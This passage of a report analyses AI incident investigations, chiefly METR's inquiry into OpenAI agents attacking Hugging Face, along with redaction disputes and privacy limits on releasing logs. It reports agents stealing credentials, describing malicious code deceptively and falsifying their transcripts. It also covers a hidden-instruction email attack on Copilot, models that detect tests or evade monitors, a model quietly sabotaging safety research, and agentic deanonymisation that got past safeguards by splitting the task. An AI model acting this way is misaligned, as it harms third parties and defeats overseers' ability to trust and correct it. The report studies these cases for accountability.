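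METR's report is stronger on the agents' reasoning because it quotes the agents. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report has no code and omits the prompt the agents received. Hugging Face's report on the attack is slightly shorter than OpenAI's but includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

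The two August reports also differ on facts. OpenAI wrote that agents turned to Hugging Face because it might host solutions relevant to their tasks, which is close to the explanation METR rejected. OpenAI also wrote that an agent found 14 user credentials on 10 July and posted them to the message board, while METR wrote that an agent found and posted two working credentials that day.

Neither difference is necessarily a contradiction. Some of the 700 agents may have been looking for answers while most were looking for information about the scorer, and the reports may count credentials differently. Both organisations had access to the agents' records, but a reader with only the two reports cannot tell which description fits the records better.

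### Missing records, AI readers and a locked model

METR is open about the weaknesses of its evidence. The final transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved the remaining 10% or so. METR estimates that 3% to 4% of the activity was lost because restarting an agent's computing environment erased the record of its recent activity. Other transcripts stop early for reasons METR could not establish. The agents had also altered small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, and an earlier AI search for deception had missed these changes.

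The message board is also an incomplete record, because agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit it. The investigators found no sign of successful editing but could not rule it out.

The investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI told them that a switch to a fresh package store on 6 July had erased the messages on the earlier board. But OpenAI wrote in its report that it had preserved the old store's data, so the earlier messages may still exist.

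Individual actions in the transcripts had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they hid a known time and predicted it from the known times around it, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show which day a project began, but may not show which of two agents had an idea first.

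Relying on AI readers is a bigger problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and the investigators had six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Semafor. One AI reader omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The team ran twelve searches across the full set but had little time to read the results of three of them.

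GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and about 5% of the agents ran on it. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to look at the case, and it suggested that the first had made the agent's behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that its AI readers lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

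The evidence that agents knew the attack was out of bounds is still fairly strong because a person can check the passages behind it. The finding that agents seldom tried to hide from humans is weaker because it depends on the AI readers not having missed such attempts.

The other model, which OpenAI had developed for internal research, accounted for about 95% of the agents, but the investigators could not use it. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could not test whether the model would do the same thing, or something worse, in a similar situation.

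### Who should set the terms

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the investigation to one after a plane crash and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the inquiry in this way. Fortune cited his comparison in arguing for a regulator that could investigate such incidents and compel companies to cooperate. Common Dreams reported that Arnold and Llerena, the LawAI researchers who had examined California's definition of an incident, also called for a deeper investigation and a federal agency to conduct such inquiries.

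The comparison is fair. OpenAI had a reason for ending the period on 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. But a crash investigator would also ask whether the manufacturer had ignored earlier warnings and whether a similar accident had happened the following week. Both had happened in this case, and the agreement covered neither.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company could remove any non-public information from their report, and they needed its permission to return. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been different without this concern.

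The arrangement did produce results quickly. METR's report came out 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, whereas the Tamiflu reviewers waited years for their documents. METR had acknowledged beforehand that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and argued that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. It praised OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

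It is a good precedent for a first inquiry but a poor one for a complete inquiry, even by METR's own standards. In late July, METR had called on companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It listed the access that investigators would need, which The Decoder summarised. The August investigation provided only part of it:

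| Access METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Transcripts of a little over 90% of message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was outside the agreed questions |
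| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

The access was better for establishing what happened than for finding out why OpenAI had ended up with a model that behaved this way.

### What a short report can answer

Most AI incidents get far less scrutiny than this one. If OpenAI had filed California's four-field form about the attack, officials would have learned about as much as the public knew in late July, when the common explanation of the motive was wrong.

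METR's own list of incidents is more informative than such a form, but it has similar limits. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a sandbox or inventing results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information for the report. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) rates each incident separately on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed and on what it did to avoid detection.

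The list is good evidence that such behaviour is not limited to one week in July. It shows which kinds occur and which METR considers worst, but readers can't verify the ratings because judging whether an agent acted "knowingly" depends on what it wrote while it was working. They also can't tell how common the behaviour is, because the list gives no denominator.

Public databases contain even less. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect their cases from news articles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that these databases, and the similar AVID, contain no activity logs, system details or information about the tools an agent used. One entry attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias" (roughly, skewed training data). The entry doesn't show whether the fault lay in the text the model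 learned from or in the instructions to the people who rated its answers, which would need different fixes. A database built from news articles in July would also have recorded the wrong motive for the Hugging Face attack.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. An investigator can find some contextual causes in a user's prompt and some system causes in the developer's change log. The parts of the activity logs that record the model's reasoning, responses and actions, and data such as timestamps, can help reveal all three kinds of cause.

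The main example Ezell and colleagues give is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what had happened. But nobody could tell from the notices whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a request from its user, or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. A developer might address the first problem by labeling outside text more clearly, but that would do little about the second. Ezell and colleagues wanted the reasoning traces to find out which it was.

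The Hugging Face attack had causes of all three kinds. The impossible tasks and the shared package store were part of the context, and the agents' false belief about the scorer was a cognitive error. METR's investigators could document both from the records. The system factors lay in training, and the public depends on OpenAI for information about those. OpenAI reported that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training happened while the unintended message boards were in use.

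The case suggests a rough division between what people can learn from a short report and what they need the records to check:

| Question | From a short, honest report | Needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, when and to whom? | Usually | The developer's logs or the victim's |
| Which model was involved? | If the company names the exact version | Records of each run |
| What were the agents trying to do? | Only the company's interpretation | Chains of thought and messages |
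| Did the agents work together? | Perhaps, but not how | Messages, and the transcripts of agents that wrote and read them |
| Could staff have stopped it sooner? | Only what the company admits | Monitoring alerts, internal messages and interviews |
| How often does this happen? | No | All runs, including uneventful ones |
| Why did the model behave this way? | Only the company's theory | Training records and use of the model |

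Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model version, basic information about the tools and the parts of the log that are not sensitive, but they do not ask companies to publish everything in the right-hand column. Developers would keep the full logs for a set initial period and give them to investigators on request. Thirty days would have been too short in OpenAI's case. Its agents were leaving each other notes by mid-May, but outside investigators did not arrive until the end of July, when the logs of those early notes would already have been deleted.

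### What an NGO could have done with the files

The message board and the 1,300 transcripts contain hacking methods and private data, but even if OpenAI had published them, a small non-profit with a few researchers could not have read them all. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only that long, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them, more than 30 years of full-time work.

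The $400,000 in credits covered the investigators' twelve searches of the full set and much other work, so a search cost less than about $33,000 on average. An NGO with one good question might be able to afford that. It would also have months to work, so it would not need the very high processing speeds that OpenAI arranged for investigators on a tight deadline.

Some useful checks would cost far less. METR sorted the messages into broad types, such as questions and results, largely with text-matching rules that an ordinary computer can apply. An NGO could also examine the disagreement about motive by choosing 50 of the 700 attackers at random and reading what each wrote just before joining in. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it couldn't distinguish 50% from 55%, but it would settle the matter if four-fifths of the agents mentioned the scorer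 and hardly any mentioned answers.

The NGO would have one advantage over the investigators, because it could choose AI models from a company with no connection to the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol would then not be judging other copies of itself. However, the NGO might have trouble with safety filters. The filters on OpenAI's models at first hindered METR's analysis because the transcripts are full of hacking. OpenAI turned them off for the team, which METR described as crucial. An NGO with an ordinary account would have to find a model that would process the material.

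The lack of staff interviews would hamper an NGO more than the lack of money. The agents' reasoning repeatedly refers to a scorer that would read their transcripts, and an NGO might well conclude that one existed. The transcripts accurately record what the agents expected, but the agents were wrong, and someone who knew OpenAI's set-up had to point this out. One OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted orders from one another so readily. An outsider would have had trouble guessing about this training from the files.

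An NGO could have tested the files for completeness by tracing random messages to their authors, which requires only the two sets of records. It could also have compared the files with Hugging Face's published timeline, as METR did when it confirmed that the agents lost access on 13 July. From the first 285 transcripts, the NGO would have discovered that about 70% of the activity was missing. But METR got roughly 1,000 more transcripts because OpenAI read its draft and chose to invite it back. An NGO working from a public release could have complained to the press about the gap, but OpenAI could have ignored the complaint.

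## What developers withhold, and what complete release would still not show

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. In the autumn of 2026, as more outsiders prepared to work inside AI companies, people began to dispute this kind of power. The dispute also matters for public release, because a company that won't let an evaluator publish a fact would also resist a law requiring the company to publish it. Even with such a law, the released data would leave gaps, because developers choose what to test and models do not always behave in tests as they do in use.

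### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI backed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported on 13 October that both companies privately wanted more say. According to Stan's summary of the story, both held to a position of strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position.

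The companies worried most that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff, could take secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters adds that both companies want trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. That gives them reason to guard real secrets and to keep bad news quiet, and readers of a redacted report can't easily tell which reason explains a cut.

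Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it reviews and approves reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. This is a large exception, since new firms are probably the least able to stand up to the company. OpenAI said it removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when the cuts are large, but that it did not want to approve whole reports.

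Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or a law, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators. The evaluators who signed up with OpenAI in November accepted redaction but insisted on the right to tell readers about the redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

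Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for its work with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so.

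Another evaluator, the non-profit Transluce, accepted a broader restriction. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, which would include a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo may need its right to describe restrictions sooner than it hoped. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

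### Thirty excerpts

OpenAI limited the evidence METR could publish in its report on the Hugging Face attack. The private version, which went to OpenAI, quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw chains of thought. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and added angle brackets where it was unsure what an agent had meant. OpenAI also had METR remove some figures and part of the name that one agent had chosen for itself.

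METR wrote that, apart from the cuts it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. There is no reason to doubt this, but a paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation. A paraphrase might turn both "this isn't part of my task" and "I shouldn't be doing this" into {The agent recognises that this is outside its task}. Only the second statement clearly expresses a scruple, so readers need the original words to judge whether the agents had scruples.

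OpenAI's reason for withholding the excerpts is less obvious. Competitors can train a model on another model's reasoning, but seventy more short excerpts would be far too few. OpenAI may have worried that the wording would reveal something about its training methods, or it may have wanted a fixed number of excerpts so that nobody had to argue over each one. METR's earlier report on GPT-5, from 2025, also left out longer extracts of reasoning, among other things. Lucas Sato of METR, who listed the omissions, said that the redactions had not affected the report's conclusions.

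### When the secret is also the evidence

Some redactions remove very little that readers need. Blacking out a stolen password in a log, for example, leaves the finding intact. Redaction is more difficult when the fact that shows the danger would also help a competitor.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example of a developer withholding evidence. METR assessed how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because, if AI helps build better AI faster and faster, models could gain dangerous abilities before anyone has tested for them. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

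A developer sometimes cannot release the evidence for a safety finding without also helping its competitors. For example, a company might find that it can improve its models twice as fast by letting an existing model run one particular kind of training experiment unaided. A regulator would learn from the evidence that the next dangerous model may arrive in half the time, but a competitor would learn which experiments to automate.

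The evidence METR saw was largely of this kind. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The public learned that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It also learned that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check that conclusion.

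Withheld details can also change the impression an accurate sentence gives. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers would hardly have suspected from the public wording.

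A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published. A law like California's, which makes companies justify each redaction, does not cover information that they never put in the document.

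METR (2026) thought the published evidence was too weak to support the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low, and agreed with it only because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR had also seen some non-public material, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. The error was small, but METR considered the survey's sample already too small, and a reader of the summary would have had little chance of finding the mistake.

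### The companies' case

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The commercial reason is a serious one, because competitors can use even a small disclosure, as Robusto, an interviewee, told Tech Brew (2025). A law that covers only some developers worsens their competitive disadvantage, because the others can read the records without publishing their own.

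Even technical details that look harmless can reveal a lot about a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the example of log-probabilities, which show the probability a model assigned to each possible next word. A researcher might want them because they make test results more precise, but an expert can also use them to work out parts of the model's size and design.

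The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies came close to an agreement to test each other's models. This is some evidence that they can tolerate scrutiny by a rival, but weak evidence that they could tolerate releasing records, because testing a model mainly shows how it behaves, while internal records may show how the company built it.

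One worry is that evaluators who review several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but think companies can probably control the risk with measures that other industries use, such as confidentiality agreements, on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of who opened which file. These measures are a good answer to companies that refuse access to selected outsiders, but they depend on knowing who the readers are, so they cannot protect a secret in a file that anyone can download.

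Preparing records also takes time. For one METR (2026) review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied five passages missing from the public version. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff with the experience to set up safe access, and suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms. Before publication, somebody would also have to check the transcripts for secrets, and the people most likely to recognise a secret are the researchers building the next model. This is a reason to give companies a reasonable deadline, or to start with the tests that support their public claims, but it isn't much of a reason to release nothing.

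The commercial argument for withholding information is strong for training methods and computing, but much weaker for ordinary test results. A competitor would learn almost nothing about building a better model from a test record showing that a model told a user claiming to be a chemistry student how to make a toxic gas.

### Choices before there is anything to release

A developer that redacted nothing could still shape the data by deciding how to test, and only some of these decisions would be detectable in the released rows.

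| Choice | Could an outsider see it in the data? | Rule that would help expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | No | A public register of planned tests, plus a required minimum |
| How hard to try | Partly, from the tools and instructions in transcripts | A record of methods, time and computing used, and reruns by outsiders |
| Which model version to test | Only if the rows identify it correctly | A code computed from the model's weights, attached to every run and release |
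| How many attempts to count | Yes, if every attempt has its own row | A counting rule fixed in the register |
| Which runs to keep | No | An automatic log of all runs, with a copy held outside the company |

Outsiders seldom notice a missing test. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. That decision became public, but readers would have no way to notice a test that a company quietly dropped from its own programme. If the company had to list its tests in a register in advance, outsiders could ask what happened to each one. The researchers who reanalysed Study 329 could identify the switched outcomes because the trial had a protocol to compare them with. A register would not reveal a test that nobody planned, so a regulator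 would have to require some tests regardless of the company's plans.

The hardest choice to check is how much effort testers put into a test. Testers who want to know the most a model can do may give it better tools, rewrite their instructions many times or retrain it to stop refusing. A transcript shows what they gave the model in that run, but not what they failed to try. Time is often short. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A record of the hours and methods would help readers recognise a test that took little effort, but finding out what a determined attacker could achieve would require more thorough testing.

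An exact model name in each row of data is useful only if the name is right and the company tested the relevant model. The company may have tested a specially tuned variant, or may have since replaced the version it tested. A code computed from the tested model's weights would change if anyone altered the model, so an inspector with access to the weights could check whether they match those of the tested model. But even a perfect record of the final version would omit earlier versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

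The number of attempts is easier to account for. If a model tries 20 hacking tasks ten times each, it might solve two on the first attempt and nine at least once. A company could report this as a success rate of 10% or 45%. If the released data has a row for each attempt, anyone can calculate both rates and decide which suits the threat. The 45% rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying without being caught.

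Discarding whole runs can mislead readers more. Suppose a company will treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least five of 20 tasks, and the model has a 25% chance of solving each one, so it solves five on average. In a single run, it has about a 41% chance of solving four or fewer and passing as safe. If the company runs the test five times and publishes only the 20 genuine rows from the lowest-scoring run, the chance that this run looks safe is 1 − 0.585⁵, or about 93%.

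Companies have good reasons to discard some runs, such as a crash or a faulty task, so banning the practice would be foolish. They could instead be required to log each run as it starts, before anyone knows the result, and to give a reason for any run they discard. If an outside body received a copy of the log every day, the company could not alter earlier entries undetected.

### Models that recognise a test

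A dataset can mislead even if the developer has left nothing out. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as a company with an implausible name or a secret document conveniently placed in the first folder. A model that notices these clues may behave better than it would with a real user, or hide an ability it would otherwise use. Apollo's essay lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing finished models.

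Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes it less useful to publish the chains of thought for outsiders to search for remarks such as "this looks like a test", because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

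In the same month, OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI associated the drop in quality with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and thought it would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

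Anyone who read only the safety research transcripts could easily have mistaken these for ordinary failures. The pattern became clear when OpenAI compared matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Outsiders could have made the same comparison from item-level data if OpenAI had already run both sets; otherwise, they would have needed access to the model. Testing rules could therefore require such matched tasks, although a model might learn to recognise those too.

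Agents can also falsify the record. The alterations METR found in the July transcripts came from agents that had worked out how to run one command while their transcript showed another. A developer should therefore keep its logs on a system the model can't reach.

Even people who have seen an accurate record may disagree about what it means. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Publishing the evidence would have let more people join the debate but might not have settled it.

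### No failures in 3,000 runs

A company might publish every transcript from 3,000 runs of a safety test, none of which contains a failure. If the model failed in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Readers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate on the test is no higher than about 0.1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives this upper limit approximately.

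Even with this result, a model that carries out a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the company would need about three million runs without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody would have noticed a failure. The limit rises quickly when these assumptions are wrong:

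| What the 3,000 clean runs were really like | Highest failure rate they leave open, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Independent and just like real use | 0.1% |
| The same, but reviewers notice only half of all failures | 0.2% |
| The model recognised 90% as tests and behaved well in those regardless | 1% in real use |
| 30 prompts, repeated 100 times each, where a prompt either always fails or never does | About 10% of prompts |
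| The model recognised every run as a test and behaved well regardless | No useful limit |

In the third case, only the 300 runs that the model took for real are informative, so the limit is 3/300, or 1%. In the fourth, the company has tested only 30 different things. Outsiders could easily find the repeated prompts in the released data. It would be much harder for them to find out how many runs the model had recognised as tests, and that number can change the result from a limit of 0.1% to no limit at all.

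Test results also don't show how agents behave in conditions the test left out. If all 3,000 runs lasted ten minutes and some customers leave agents running for days, the results give no upper bound on the failure rate in those longer runs. The Hugging Face attack grew out of many agents finding a way to communicate, so thousands of runs without a failure by a single isolated agent would not have ruled it out.

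### Would compulsory release make companies test less?

A developer that has to publish whatever it finds can avoid embarrassment by not testing. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, and finding that flaw early saves the company $5 million. On average, the company gains $400,000 from the test, which is a tenth of $5 million minus the cost of testing. If the company must also publish the flaw, and the bad publicity costs $8 million, each discovery leaves it $3 million worse off. With the cost of testing included, the company now loses $400,000 on average, so it will skip the test if it cares only about money.

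The figures are invented, but METR had a similar worry about discouraging openness when it drafted its report on OpenAI. That worry was about voluntary sharing, which a company can stop. A company legally required to publish could not stop, but it could still run fewer tests or write less down.

A developer required to release its records would probably still keep transcripts, because software produces them automatically and developers need them to find faults and improve their models. Staff can much more easily stop writing candid memos about what the results mean, or discuss them by phone instead. Companies can also drop optional measurements. Anthropic published the results of a staff survey on how much more productive its Mythos model had made employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long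 people had spent answering it, and suggested that Anthropic could reasonably leave such surveys out of future system cards if it didn't find them informative. That was sensible advice, but following it would give the public one less measurement.

Other industries offer little direct evidence on whether publication rules lead companies to collect less data. Drug companies can't respond to such rules by giving up clinical trials, because regulators demand trials before they approve a drug, and carmakers can't choose whether the crashes they must report happen. Drug companies can still fail to collect inconvenient details. Roche's trials of Tamiflu, for example, never defined pneumonia. Fear of publication can hardly explain this, though, since Roche had little reason then to expect that outsiders would see its full reports.

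AI incidents with an outside victim are like car crashes in that the victim has evidence and may speak first. But a company can often skip an internal test without anyone else knowing, so the risk of discouraging safety work is greatest for these tests. A law that required companies to publish the results would also have to require them to run the tests. In the example above, a penalty of more than $400,000 for skipping the test would make the test worth running again. The law could also make discovering a flaw less damaging to the company by leaving staff's private opinions out of the release and allowing time for repairs before publication. These measures still would not make a reluctant company test as thoroughly as it could.

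## Privacy limits: user conversations and re-identification

Publishing laboratory tests would expose few people's private lives, because testers invent most of the requests. If a tester poses as a chemistry student and asks for a toxic gas, the developer can't cite the student's privacy as a reason to withhold that row. Records of real use contain more private information. An agent that breaks into a company's systems may copy the customer list into the transcript. A misuse file describes people the developer suspects, perhaps wrongly in some cases. Conversations about self-harm contain medical details, often about relatives as well as the user.

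Private user conversations are often the best evidence of real harm. A laboratory test can show how a model responds to an invented plea for help, but not how it responded to a real person who came back every night for two months.

### Identifying people without their names

Data holders have long tried to solve this problem by removing names, with poor results. In 2006 AOL published its users' web searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. The same year, two computer scientists identified people in Netflix's published film ratings by matching those ratings with ones on the film site IMDb. Re-identification used to take expertise and a lot of manual effort, but AI agents now do much of it.

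In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with professionals about how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists among them. A language model read all 125 interviews with scientists and picked out the 24 that mentioned a published paper or thesis. For each of these, an agent searched the web for publications that matched the project described in the interview and rated its confidence in each candidate. Li repeated the searches until they produced no new matches with "very high" confidence, then checked the seven interviews that had a match at that level.

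Six of the seven matches held up, a quarter of the 24 interviews and about 5% of all the scientists. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search, but some matches were to theses, which have one author. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review, so that scientist may become identifiable once the paper appears. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this because Li could split the job into harmless-looking tasks.

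Some of the scientists had admitted doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, and they might reasonably have kept quiet if they had expected readers to identify them.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches (3.4%). The dataset doesn't include the true identities, so some may be wrong.

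To measure success against known answers, the researchers had a model write 822 similar interviews, each based on a real person who had answered questions on Reddit and linked to a public web page. The five best of the 15 AI set-ups they tried each identified 47% or 48% of these people. These rates can't be taken as estimates for ordinary chatbot users, because everyone in the sample had posted a lot about themselves online. The risk varied by occupation. On average, the set-ups confidently identified about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors.

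Wen and Li then tested the usual safeguard by running a standard program that masks the names of people, places and organisations on 143 of the interviews that at least one set-up had identified. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Masking cut the average success rate from 75% to 62%, while replacing identifying details with false ones cut it to 34%. But a safety researcher can hardly use a transcript in which the user's age or medication may be false.

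Masking fails because ordinary details can identify people too. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is the night nurse at the only clinic on an island, that her brother died in the ferry accident in March, and that she has stopped taking her medication. The message contains no names, but anyone with access to a local newspaper could probably work out who she is. Her employer could then read the rest of the conversation knowing it was hers. Deleting the job, the accident and the date would protect her better, but a researcher may need some of those facts to judge whether the chatbot's reply was dangerous.

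Removing names therefore doesn't protect users well enough to make their conversations public. It is still a sensible precaution when the readers are known and have promised not to try to identify anyone.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

On 10 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified user conversations in a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company, partly because they believe ChatGPT reproduces their articles. To find out how often it does, they first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and eventually settled for 20 million. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business customers, according to *OpenAI slams court order*.

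OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers themselves had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI argued that because people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters and ask about their immigration status, it should search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. It also pointed out that its de-identification process was not meant to remove private material that identifies nobody. The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern a pretext.

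OpenAI's concern for its users' privacy was legitimate, whatever its motives. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the order, describes a conversation from a much smaller collection that included the names of a user's children. The user had asked ChatGPT to draft a police complaint. But if OpenAI had chosen the relevant conversations, the publishers could not have known how many it had missed. OpenAI's first search of its own records after the Hugging Face attack missed about 70% of the relevant activity.

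District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He rejected both the proposed search and the privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the documents' relevance.

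The order gives the conversations to the publishers' side, not to the public. A related order, described in a later filing by OpenAI (2025), also gives them to the plaintiffs in a parallel class action. Ars Technica reported OpenAI's statement that the publishers can search the data but can't copy or print anything not directly relevant to the case. An expert who found dangerous medical advice while searching for newspaper articles presumably couldn't copy or print it.

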